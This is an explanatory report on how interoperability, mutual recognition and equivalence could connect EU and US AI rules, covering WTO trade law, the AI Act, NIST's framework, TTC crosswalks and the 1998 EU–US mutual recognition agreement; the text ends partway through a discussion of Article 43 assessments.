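# Interoperability, mutual recognition and equivalence of AI rules between the European Union and the United States

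## Three ways to accept another government's rules, and the two AI regimes they would connect

Interoperability, mutual recognition and equivalence are trade-law tools that let companies sell a product or service across a border without having to meet two complete sets of rules. Governments have long used them for goods such as medicines, electrical equipment and telephones, and officials in the European Union and the United States have more recently tried to extend them to artificial intelligence. The EU has a binding statute, the AI Act, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and its best-known national instrument is voluntary guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency.

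Suppose an Ohio company sells employers in Columbus and Lyon software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so for the French customers the company will have to run a risk-management system, govern its training data, keep logs, design for human oversight, assess the system against the Act's requirements and register it. For the Columbus customers, it has to comply with older laws against job discrimination and perhaps show a purchaser that it has followed the NIST guidance. Much of the work overlaps, including testing for bias, but neither side has to accept the other's checks. A large firm can absorb the duplication, but the WTO secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) warns that fragmented AI rules would damage the trade prospects of small businesses in particular.

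### One helmet, two markets

The differences between the three approaches are easier to see with bicycle helmets than with software. Under the US federal standard, testers drop a helmet onto a flat anvil at about 6.2 metres per second, and it passes if the dummy head inside registers no more than 300 times the acceleration of gravity. The European standard uses a slower drop, about 5.4 metres per second, but a tighter limit of 250. Neither standard is clearly stricter, and a manufacturer selling in both places has to meet both.

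Interoperability leaves both standards unchanged. The two governments agree on, say, the dummy heads, the vocabulary and the layout of test reports, so that a maker can use the same equipment and much of the same paperwork for both tests. This saves the maker some engineering time, but the maker still needs two approvals.

Mutual recognition of conformity assessment saves the maker more. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements, and either the maker or an outside body may carry it out. Under mutual recognition, an approved laboratory in Ohio runs the European test, at the European speed and against the European limit, and European authorities accept its certificate. A laboratory in Lyon can do the same for the American test. The maker no longer has to ship helmets to a second laboratory abroad and wait for the results. But a helmet that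 registers 270 in the European test still can't be sold in Europe.

Under mutual recognition of rules, that helmet can enter the market if it meets the American standard. Each side admits products that satisfy the other's rules, so the maker needs only one design and one test. People often use "mutual recognition" for accepting both certificates and rules, which causes a lot of confusion. Accepting certificates only saves the maker from using a second laboratory, while accepting rules means it doesn't have to comply with a second body of law.

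Equivalence can look much the same to a manufacturer, but it is one jurisdiction's decision that complying with another's rules achieves its own aims and so counts as compliance. European officials might conclude that a limit of 300 at the higher speed protects a cyclist about as well as 250 at the lower speed, admit American helmets for that reason, and ask for nothing in return. They could also change their minds after a series of injuries.

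### What WTO members have promised

The treaty basis for these approaches is the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), which covers product regulations, standards and conformity assessment and binds both the EU and the United States. Broadly, its members made their strongest commitments on the approach that requires the least of them.

Under Article 2.4, when a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is close to completion, it "shall use" that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. This obligation is binding, and another member can bring a dispute over it. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that accords with the standard and pursues one of certain named aims, such as health or safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle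 to trade unless shown otherwise.

The agreement puts less pressure on governments to follow international standards for AI than it seems to. Da Fonseca Azevedo points out in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024) that it doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international, and that the AI standards written so far are largely guidelines, which leave governments plenty of room when they write laws. A WTO panel also read the presumption narrowly in the dispute over Australia's plain tobacco packaging, holding that a regulation must accord with the standard itself, not just borrow relevant parts of it.

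Article 6.1 covers test results and certificates. Members "shall ensure, whenever possible" that they accept the results of other members' procedures, even where those differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give an equivalent assurance of conformity. "Shall" is strong language, but the importing government decides in the first instance whether the assurance is equivalent. It may also want to discuss the foreign laboratory's competence beforehand, and may accept results only from designated bodies. Article 6.3 covers mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), in which two parties accept each other's conformity assessment. Under its much weaker wording, members "are encouraged", when another member asks, "to be willing to enter into negotiations".

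Article 2.7 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to "give positive consideration to accepting as equivalent" each other's technical regulations, provided they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. A government that studies a foreign rule in good faith and then rejects it has probably complied.

Most of the binding US rules written specifically for AI come from the states, which also complicates the American side. Under Articles 3.1 and 7.1, national governments only have to take "such reasonable measures as may be available" to make local governments comply. But Article 3.5 makes them fully responsible for local governments' observance of the rules on technical regulations, so the federal government could in principle be held responsible for a state law.

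### How recognition works inside the EU

The EU has gone much further among its own members, starting with a court ruling rather than an agreement between governments. German authorities had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, because it contained less than the 25 per cent alcohol that German law required of fruit liqueurs. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep it out. The ruling established mutual recognition of rules, under which goods lawfully made and marketed in one member state may in principle be sold in the others, unless the importing state can show that a restriction is necessary for a purpose such as public health or consumer protection.

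Regulation 2019/515, which has applied since April 2020, sets out a procedure for mutual recognition of goods that EU-wide rules do not cover. A trader may sign a declaration that the goods are lawfully on sale in one member state. An authority in another member state that wants to block them must assess them, give its reasons in writing and tell the trader what remedies are available.

For riskier goods, the EU replaces national rules with common ones. Legislators write essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve but leave out the engineering detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Where the law requires an outside assessment,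 a notified body (an organisation designated by a member state for the task) carries it out. The maker then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking, which allows the product to be sold throughout the single market.

The AI Act copies this design, which gives the standards bodies a good deal of power. A provider may interpret the essential requirements for itself, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought this "easier said than done" and argued that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. The Act's articles are therefore only part of what an American developer has to match.

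Recognition inside the EU works because of institutions that have no authority in the United States, so the single market is a limited model for a transatlantic agreement. If a Spanish notified body certifies carelessly, Spanish authorities must deal with it under EU law, the Commission can take Spain to court if they do not, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the law means. A French inspector who finds a dangerous product can pull it from the shelves and alert colleagues across the Union. The Commission can stop accepting certificates from a laboratory in Ohio, but it cannot supervise the American officials who approved the laboratory, and the Court of Justice's rulings do not bind American courts. An agreement has to provide some substitute for this oversight, which is why Article 39 of the AI Act admits foreign assessment bodies only where their country has an agreement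 with the EU.

Even among its own members, the EU chose a single AI law over mutual recognition of national rules under the logic of Cassis de Dijon. Smuha (2025) explains in an introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that one of the two main motives for the AI Act was the fear that member states would adopt diverging national rules. Wholesale recognition of American rules seems unlikely any time soon if countries that share a court preferred common rules to accepting one another's.

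### Is an AI model a product?

The TBT Agreement covers "all products", and its first annex expressly excludes services. A surgical robot that contains AI is a good, so the agreement covers the robot and its built-in software. Downloaded software is harder to classify, and a language model that runs on a server in Virginia and is used over the internet by a customer in Lyon is harder still.

The best evidence for TBT coverage is what governments have done. In November 2021 the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT Committee, and da Fonseca Azevedo reports that the notification covered AI systems "embedded or not embedded into physical products". China raised the draft as a trade concern in the committee in March 2022. It objected to the broad definition of an AI system and to regulators' access to source code, and later to the conformity assessment procedures and penalties. The EU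 responded to the substance of these objections. By July 2024, according to da Fonseca Azevedo's hand-classified count, members had notified about 500 measures on digital products and raised 51 concerns. The AI Act's drafting also supports TBT coverage. Smuha calls it product safety legislation at heart, and providers of high-risk recruitment software will affix a CE marking much as toy makers do.

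This practice suggests that the agreement covers the notified measures, but it is weak evidence. A government loses little by notifying a measure that later turns out to fall outside the agreement, and a committee discussion is not a ruling on whether the agreement applies.

The text of the annex supports the opposite view, and it is hard to get around for a model that never leaves its server. Ko (2026), in a Korean-language article on the AI Act and the TBT Agreement, adds that the agreement's drafters had static, tangible goods in mind, while AI mixes goods with services and keeps changing after its assessment. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, gives the example of AI car navigation, which a driver can buy as a dedicated device or as a phone app. Sekine analyses the AI Act mainly under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), partly because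 the EU has sided with the countries that want services rules to apply even where a tangible product could deliver the same service. That position fits poorly with the EU's 2021 notification. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, tests the Act against both agreements, and *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, treats the classification as unresolved and as a strategic choice.

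TBT rules seem most likely to apply to AI inside physical products, and GATS to models that customers reach online. Which of the two covers downloads is open to dispute. The same article of the AI Act could therefore fall under different trade rules depending on how the customer gets the system.

The choice matters because GATS offers much less to anyone seeking recognition. Under Article VII, a member "may" recognise licences, certifications or requirements met in another country, by agreement or on its own initiative, but it has no duty like the one in TBT Article 6.1 to accept foreign results whenever possible. Article VII also concerns the authorisation and certification of service *suppliers*, so it suits accountants better than language models. Kanth (2026), reporting in *WTO* on a WTO meeting of June 2026, describes it simply as dealing with professional qualifications. A member that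 recognises one country's certificates must also give other interested members an adequate chance to negotiate something comparable, so an EU–US arrangement could bring requests from China.

GATS does offer an indirect route to recognition, though it would be slow and uncertain. Sekine reasons that the high-risk requirements probably count as "technical standards" under Article VI, which limits unduly burdensome regulation in sectors a member has opened to foreign suppliers. If the EU had to defend the requirements under the exceptions in Article XIV, it would need to show that no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. A complainant could argue that accepting foreign test results is such an alternative.

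### The AI Act and the NIST framework

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. In the top tier, it bans nine practices, by the count on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems form the next tier, and most of the Act's duties apply to them. Some are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others are stand-alone systems used in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and generators of synthetic media, and the Act adds no duties for most other systems.

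The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before it affixes the CE marking. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does that assessment itself.

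A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must document the model, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises these obligations directly. General-purpose models are not certified by notified bodies and carry no CE marking, so mutual recognition of conformity assessment cannot apply to the part of the Act that matters most to the leading American developers.

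An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
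| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A lack of standards was one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. By then the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to a code of practice. The European Parliament researchers note that the code cannot give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard gives.

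The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework that NIST published in January 2023. It has four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. *Map* involves identifying a system's context and what could go wrong, *measure* involves testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* involves ranking them and acting on them. NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, able to resist attacks and recover from them, transparent (with someone accountable for it), possible for people to understand, protective of privacy, and fair, which includes managing harmful bias. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, and the framework sets no pass mark.

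As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Federal agencies apply older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product safety, and some states have written AI laws. TBT Article 2.7 therefore has little to apply to, because it concerns *technical regulations*, which the agreement defines as documents with which compliance is mandatory, and the AI RMF is voluntary. Even if the Commission wanted to declare American AI rules equivalent, there would be no general federal rulebook to recognise. Federal officials can still offer shared terms and methods, and the joint roadmap that the EU–US Trade and Technology Council issued in 2022 began with those.

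## Interoperability: the joint roadmap, shared terms and crosswalks

The Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which the EU and the United States set up in 2021, was a forum where ministers and officials could agree on plans but not binding rules. Its main plan for AI was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, dated 1 December 2022. The timing was good because the AI Act was still a proposal and NIST was on the second draft of the AI RMF, so officials could in principle bring the two texts closer before either was final.

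### What the roadmap promised

The roadmap has three strands: shared terminology, technical standards and tools, and the monitoring and measuring of AI risks. Each strand was to have its own group of experts, and none of the work had a deadline. In the short term, the groups would mostly prepare by writing work plans, mapping the terms each side already used, surveying international standards, and agreeing on criteria for choosing tools and a method for tracking risks. Later they would fill a public repository of metrics and methods, keep a tracker of AI risks that drew on real incidents, and create benchmarks and tests.

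The joint roadmap avoids making commitments about regulation. It states that choosing metrics for the repository "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". On trade law, both sides only "aim to act as a model for others" by adhering to the WTO's TBT principles, which includes using international standards "as appropriate" as a basis for regulation. TBT Article 2.4 already requires much the same in firmer language, so the roadmap gave companies nothing new to rely on.

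Measured against its own list, the roadmap delivered the words and very little of the measurement.

| Planned in 2022 | What appeared |
|---|---|
| Shared terms | Two editions, in May 2023 and April 2024 |
| Survey of international standards | Experts had mapped each side's participation by May 2023 |
| Repository of metrics and methods | No sign of a joint one |
| Tracker of AI risks | No sign of a joint one |
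| Joint tests and benchmarks | No sign of any under the TTC |

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to, because the OECD, whose AI principles both sides endorse, runs a public catalogue of AI tools and metrics and a monitor of AI incidents. Both sides expected the joint roadmap to build on this work. But the catalogue is open to all sorts of tools, so a listing doesn't mean that Brussels and Washington both trust a tool's results. The two sides agreed on some vocabulary but never on test methods, which would probably have saved companies the most money because a laboratory could have run one test for both sets of customers.

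### Sixty-five terms, and forty-one left out

In 2023, the terminology group published the first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which defines 65 terms. For each term, the experts looked for an EU definition and a US one in official documents, standards and research, then chose or wrote a joint definition.

This was easy for terms like "profiling", where both columns hold the same definition, from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. "Reliability" was harder. The EU column describes a system that behaves as expected even on new inputs, while the US column gives a statistical definition based on how close a first estimate comes to later ones. The experts chose the EU version. For "trustworthy AI" they kept both, putting the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) before NIST's seven characteristics. The combined entry is hard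 to disagree with, but it leaves developers with two concepts to satisfy.

Most of the 65 terms are technical, such as "neural network" and "data poisoning". The governance cluster has only two entries, "auditability" and "standard". The experts set aside another 41 terms as "pending" because legislators or other institutions were still defining them, and the group did not want to interfere. "Validation" appears on both lists.

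The pending list included "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "provider", "conformity", "importer" and "substantial modification". The AI Act attaches legal duties to these terms. The definition of "AI system" determines whether the Act applies to a piece of software. The "provider" is the company that must put a high-risk system through its conformity assessment, and a "substantial modification" generally requires a new assessment. The roadmap had named "risk" and "harm" among the key terms that needed compatible definitions. By leaving these terms pending, the experts avoided a clash with the legislators but gave up the chance to influence the definitions that would matter most to companies.

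A call for comments in October and November 2023 drew 34 contributions, and the second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in April 2024. The new edition added 13 terms, including "prompt" and "confabulation", and amended 24. The experts discarded comments about pending terms. Another 24 of the original terms attracted no comments, which the experts read as evidence of "an emerging consensus". That conclusion seems too strong, since the 34 contributors had four weeks to reply and may have had other priorities.

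Four of the 13 additions correspond to terms from the pending list: "AI system", "life cycle", "training data" and "deep fake". The experts took the definition of "deep fake" from the AI Act and adapted "training data" from it, a few weeks after the European Parliament voted for the text. Their definition of "AI system" came from the OECD, and the Act's definition follows the OECD's closely. This close match, for which the OECD deserves most of the credit, is the best result in either edition because a company can use nearly the same test on both sides of the Atlantic to decide whether it has an AI system.

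"Risk", "harm", "provider" and "conformity" remained undefined, even though the Act's text had by then settled the EU definitions of "risk" and "provider". In the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, whereas in the AI RMF it combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which may be good, bad or both. An American company could therefore include both faster hiring and unfair rejections in one NIST risk assessment, but for the Act's purposes it would have to deal with the harms separately.

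### One row of NIST's crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the elements of one framework to those of another. On 26 January 2023, the same day it released the AI RMF, NIST published a two-page draft *Crosswalk* for comment. The draft lists the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI beside words from four other documents, including the proposed AI Act. Most cells in the AI Act column contain only a word or two, and none gives an article number.

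In the row for "valid and reliable", the AI Act column lists "robustness", "validation" and "accuracy". Accuracy and robustness later became part of the title of Article 15 of the adopted Act, along with cybersecurity, but validation is not one of that article's requirements. The Act uses the word mainly in Article 10, for the datasets that developers use to tune a model, and in Article 17, for the test procedures in a provider's quality management system. A reader therefore needs to know the Act fairly well to find the row useful.

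Take the Ohio company from the previous section, which sells software that ranks job applicants, and suppose that it has followed the AI RMF closely. It will have tested whether the software is accurate and reliable in conditions like those its customers face, and it will have documented the results and their limits. To satisfy Article 15, it would still have to:

- reach a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that is appropriate to the software's purpose, and keep it there throughout the software's life, where the AI RMF lets the company set its own tolerance for risk;
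- declare the accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for its French customers;
- take technical and organisational measures to make the software as resilient as possible to errors and faults;
- reduce the risk of feedback loops if the software keeps learning after sale, so that biased rankings don't become the data for the next round;
- protect the software against attacks such as poisoned training data or CVs that someone has doctored to fool it, a subject that NIST's table puts in a different row.

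The company would also have to meet the Act's other requirements on documentation, conformity assessment and registration, and a regulator could fine it if it did not. Much of its testing would still be useful, but the crosswalk does not show which parts.

NIST has not replaced the draft with a crosswalk to the Act as adopted. In June 2026, NIST's public list, *Crosswalk Documents*, still had only the January 2023 table for the Act, which refers to the "Proposed EU AI Act". Work on crosswalks to other countries' documents has gone further. NIST listed one to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, in October 2023, and Singapore's digital regulator added another for NIST's guidance on generative AI in May 2025. Japan's AI safety institute worked with NIST on terminology in April 2024 and on concepts that September. A Korean crosswalk followed in December 2024.

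The Singaporean, Japanese and Korean documents are voluntary guidance, like the AI RMF, which may explain why those crosswalks were easier to produce. If one of them contains a mistake, no company breaks the law by relying on it. An official crosswalk for the AI Act would encourage companies to treat it as legal advice, and neither NIST nor the Commission has much reason to want that.

### Why a crosswalk has no legal effect

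NIST says that including a crosswalk in its list does not imply that it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. Outsiders submit many of the entries, and Microsoft wrote the one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Before posting a crosswalk, NIST staff check that it represents the AI RMF accurately, that the other resource is free to use and that the crosswalk doesn't advertise a product. The published criteria do not require the crosswalk to represent the other document accurately, which is what a company worried about EU law would care about.

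Unlike a crosswalk, a harmonised standard gives companies that follow it a presumption of compliance under Article 40 of the AI Act once its reference is published in the Official Journal, and a regulator would have to rebut that presumption. A crosswalk offers some evidence of good practice, and the regulator can decide how much weight to give it. A few American state laws give the AI RMF legal weight, but the AI Act does not.

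EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first European standard under the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy-tracking service, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission published its reference on 14 October. Between those dates, a company that followed the whole standard had no presumption in its favour, because the presumption depends on publication. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite, but the European Parliament researchers found the rest still in development in October 2026. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, explains that the standard supports Article 17, on quality management. Even a European company therefore still had no harmonised standard to follow for the accuracy and robustness duties in Article 15.

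The process has also drawn complaints about its openness. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the European quality management standard for the AI Act, although it had seemed the obvious link between the EU and US frameworks. Companies anywhere can be certified to it, and Microsoft's crosswalk shows how it relates to the AI RMF. The 2022 roadmap also described how European standards bodies would adopt suitable international standards and propose them as harmonised ones. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that ISO/IEC 42001 was left out because the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act's final text.

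The mismatch is partly one of purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI according to its own objectives, while the Act's quality management system exists to ensure that a provider complies with a statute that protects other people. A company with the ISO certificate will already have much of what it needs, such as assigned responsibilities, internal audits and records, but would still have to check these against EN 18286 and fill the gaps. The EU could probably defend this choice under the exception in TBT Article 2.4, but nobody has tested this.

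### The case for crosswalks

The case for this work doesn't depend on its having legal force. In the first edition of the shared terms, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's experts argued that compatible approaches to risk would increase legal certainty, help identify new risks sooner and reduce compliance costs. The argument is strongest for the evidence that companies collect. Suppose the Ohio company tests whether its software ranks men and women with equivalent CVs differently. If both frameworks mean roughly the same thing by "harmful bias", and a good table shows where the result belongs in each, the engineers can run and document the test once, then use the same report for a customer in Columbus and in the technical documentation for Lyon.

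Large companies can pay lawyers to make such a table. A company of twenty people may not know which of its existing records are relevant to EU law, so a free and reliable table would help it more.

The saving is hard to estimate, and neither edition of the terminology gives a figure, nor does NIST's list. Counting matched clauses wouldn't measure it, because a single unmatched duty can delay a sale, while dozens of matched ones save an afternoon each. There is also some danger that a manager who sees "risk" in both columns will assume one risk assessment is enough, even though the two definitions differ.

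On balance, the defenders seem right that crosswalks are worth having, since they take little effort and commit nobody to anything. But their value depends on someone with authority keeping them up to date, and nobody has done that for the AI Act.

### After the last TTC meeting

The TTC's ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024, in Leuven, Belgium. There is no sign that they have met in that format since, or that either side has formally closed the TTC. Trade officials still hold talks based on a joint statement from August 2025. On 30 November 2026, EU trade ministers discussed transatlantic cooperation by video link with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). The Council's summary mentions neither AI nor the TTC.

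The main obstacle may be distrust rather than policy. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance, but that distrust hinders even technical cooperation. He traces the break to the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026. This is one analyst's reading, informed by workshops he ran, but other reports fit it. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described European reluctance to go along with an American plan. The United States did not sign that month's Paris Call on AI safety.

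Access to American models has been a more urgent worry for European leaders than terminology. In June 2026 the US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. As Hürriyet Daily News reported in *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded at the G7 summit that citizens and companies on both sides should be able to use the best models safely. Shared terms and crosswalks can make it cheaper to show that a model is safe, but they don't help when a government blocks the model's export.

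At their April 2024 meeting, the EU and the United States promised a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept it within NIST. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. The EU and the United States also joined an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. That network is probably their main technical contact now, since no bilateral programme with published results seems to have replaced the TTC's groups.

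The American half of the crosswalk may change too. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. NIST does not appear to have issued a revised framework, and its June 2026 list of crosswalks still named only version 1.0. A revision would most likely affect the row "fair – with harmful bias managed", which the 2023 table matches to non-discrimination in the AI Act. The Ohio company would still have to test for discrimination under EU law, but the American framework might no longer cover that work.

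## Mutual recognition: accepting each other's tests and certificates

A crosswalk can show a company which of its records might be useful abroad, but no foreign regulator has to accept them. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) requires regulators to accept test results and certificates from approved bodies. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998. It doesn't cover AI, but an agreement on AI certificates would probably work similarly and could fail for the same reasons.

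### How the 1998 agreement works

Under the European Community and the United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), each side keeps its own rules and lets approved bodies on the other side check products against them. Article 4 makes clear that neither side is accepting the other's standards. Suppose a laboratory in California wants to certify radios for the European market:

1. An American authority checks that the laboratory is competent to apply the EU's rules. For radios that authority is NIST. According to NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*, applicants that meet the requirements are nominated to the European Commission.
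2. The EU has 60 days to confirm or oppose the nomination. If it contests the laboratory's competence with documented evidence, the laboratory stays off the list, and a joint committee may order a check.
3. Once the laboratory is on the list, it assesses radios against EU rules, and the EU must accept its results.
4. NIST keeps monitoring the laboratory, and the two sides compare how they supervise such bodies.
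5. If European officials come to doubt the laboratory, they give their reasons in writing and it can respond. If the joint committees can't settle the matter, in two stages of ten days each, the EU can have it suspended. Its earlier results normally remain valid.

European laboratories get onto the American list in a similar way. In Compliance Magazine's *New U.S./EU conformity assessment bodies for EMC, Telecom equipment* reported that in December 2011 the two sides added laboratories in California and Texas that could test to EU requirements and a laboratory in Sweden that could test to US requirements.

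Each side has one vote on the joint committee, and decisions must be unanimous. Regulators can still pull a certified product from the market if they find it is unsafe or breaks their rules.

### Six annexes with very different results

The framework has no effect on a product unless an annex covers its sector. The 1998 agreement has six annexes, and different American agencies were often responsible for implementing them.

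| Annex | US agency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | In operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | FCC | In operation |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Stalled |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Stalled |
| Manufacturing practice for medicines | FDA | Stalled, then replaced in 2017 |
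| Recreational craft | Coast Guard | Unclear how much boat makers have used it |

Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, attribute much of this pattern to who wanted each annex. The telecoms industry had pushed for recognition, and in 1998 the FCC began to let private laboratories certify new equipment, which only the FCC could do before. European laboratories could therefore join a system the FCC was already building for American ones.

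Electrical safety had no such support in the United States. American manufacturers could already sell most electrical goods in Europe based on their own declarations, while European manufacturers needed an OSHA-approved laboratory to certify equipment for American workplaces. The annex therefore offered almost nothing to American firms, although it would have helped European firms considerably. It would also have exposed the laboratories that OSHA had already approved to new competitors. By May 2002, according to a trade-press report that Nicolaidis and Shaffer cite, the EU was ready to withdraw from the annex.

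The EU later went further and asked the United States to accept manufacturers' own declarations for electrical products too. OSHA refused in December 2010, mainly because nobody had supplied good enough evidence that workers would still be well protected, which it had to show before changing its rules. It also lacked the power to recall unsafe products, and it estimated that policing self-declaration would cost about $360 million a year, compared with $1 million for its existing programme. Some of the evidence against self-declaration came from testing companies that stood to lose business, and OSHA acknowledged that one of them, UL, hadn't explained its methods. But it found that the EU had given no figures to support the view that the risks were manageable. OSHA also rejected the argument that it should accept self-declaration because Europe already accepted it from American manufacturers.

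The medical device annex, which covered reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations (FDA, 1998), met similar resistance. Nicolaidis and Shaffer write that American trade officials wanted an agreement, but that the FDA and OSHA were reluctant to rely on foreign certification and obstructed the agreement where they thought it compromised their missions. The FDA's reluctance is understandable, since it would take much of the blame for a faulty pacemaker and get little credit for cheaper exports. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen also distrusted these agreements because corporations influenced their design.

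In 2004, the Commission concluded that "traditional" mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), which recognise certificates without aligning the rules behind them, had proved unattainable. It preferred agreements based on common or equivalent standards. The telecoms annex suggests that this conclusion was too broad, but the Commission had a point that traditional MRAs are costly, because laboratories have to learn two sets of rules and manufacturers may still need two versions of a product.

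A separate agreement on marine equipment avoids that problem. The U.S. Coast Guard says the agreement aims to let a manufacturer reach several markets by complying with one set of requirements, so it is a form of mutual recognition of rules. Golberg, in *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check*, counts marine equipment among the sectors with positive results but finds that the 1998 agreement has "not generated expected results".

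### Why medicine inspections worked the second time

The clearest success came when the EU and the United States replaced one of the failed annexes, the one on medicine factories, in 2017. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of every EU member state. Each side can now usually rely on the other's reports about factories in the other's territory instead of inspecting them again.

This kind of trust was easier to build because the inspectors work for governments and don't depend on fees from manufacturers who could go elsewhere, and because the FDA could evaluate one national authority at a time. The FDA also had something to gain. Years earlier, one of its officials had told Shaffer that fewer tests in Europe would free resources for products made elsewhere, such as surgical gloves from Malaysia.

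### What Article 39 of the AI Act allows

The AI Act allows a similar arrangement. Under *Article 39*, as published by the European Commission, a body from a country "with which the Union has concluded an agreement" may do the work of a notified body. It must meet the requirements of Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

Article 31 requires notified bodies to be competent, independent of the providers they assess, able to protect confidential information, and established under the law of a member state. A body established under American law can't meet the last requirement, which is presumably why Article 39 accepts equivalent compliance.

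The European Commission's *Recital 127* page suggests that the 1998 MRA is not enough, although Article 39 leaves room to argue otherwise because it doesn't specify what the agreement must cover. The recital, which helps interpret the Act but isn't binding, refers to an agreement "to that extent", meaning one that provides for recognition of these assessments. None of the MRA's six annexes covers AI as such, so the United States would almost certainly need a new annex or a new agreement. There is no sign that the EU has concluded such an agreement for the AI Act with any country, although under the recital the Commission should pursue them. The recital also links mutual recognition to the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement.

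### Two American systems under Article 43

Many American companies would gain nothing from a mutual recognition agreement. Recognition only helps when an outside body assesses a high-risk system, and Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who does the assessment.

The Ohio company that sells software for ranking job applicants does its own assessment under Article 43. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration. It can do this in Ohio, and no laboratory issues a certificate for European authorities to recognise. According to its preamble, the 1998 agreement isn't intended to affect systems of self-assessment. The company's main expense is meeting the Act's requirements, all of which would still apply under an MRA.

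Suppose a company in Virginia sells European stadiums a system that compares faces in camera footage with a list of banned spectators, and that this use is lawful. This is remote biometric identification, one of the few stand-alone uses for which the Act may require a notified body. If the company fully applies harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, it may assess the system itself or use a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

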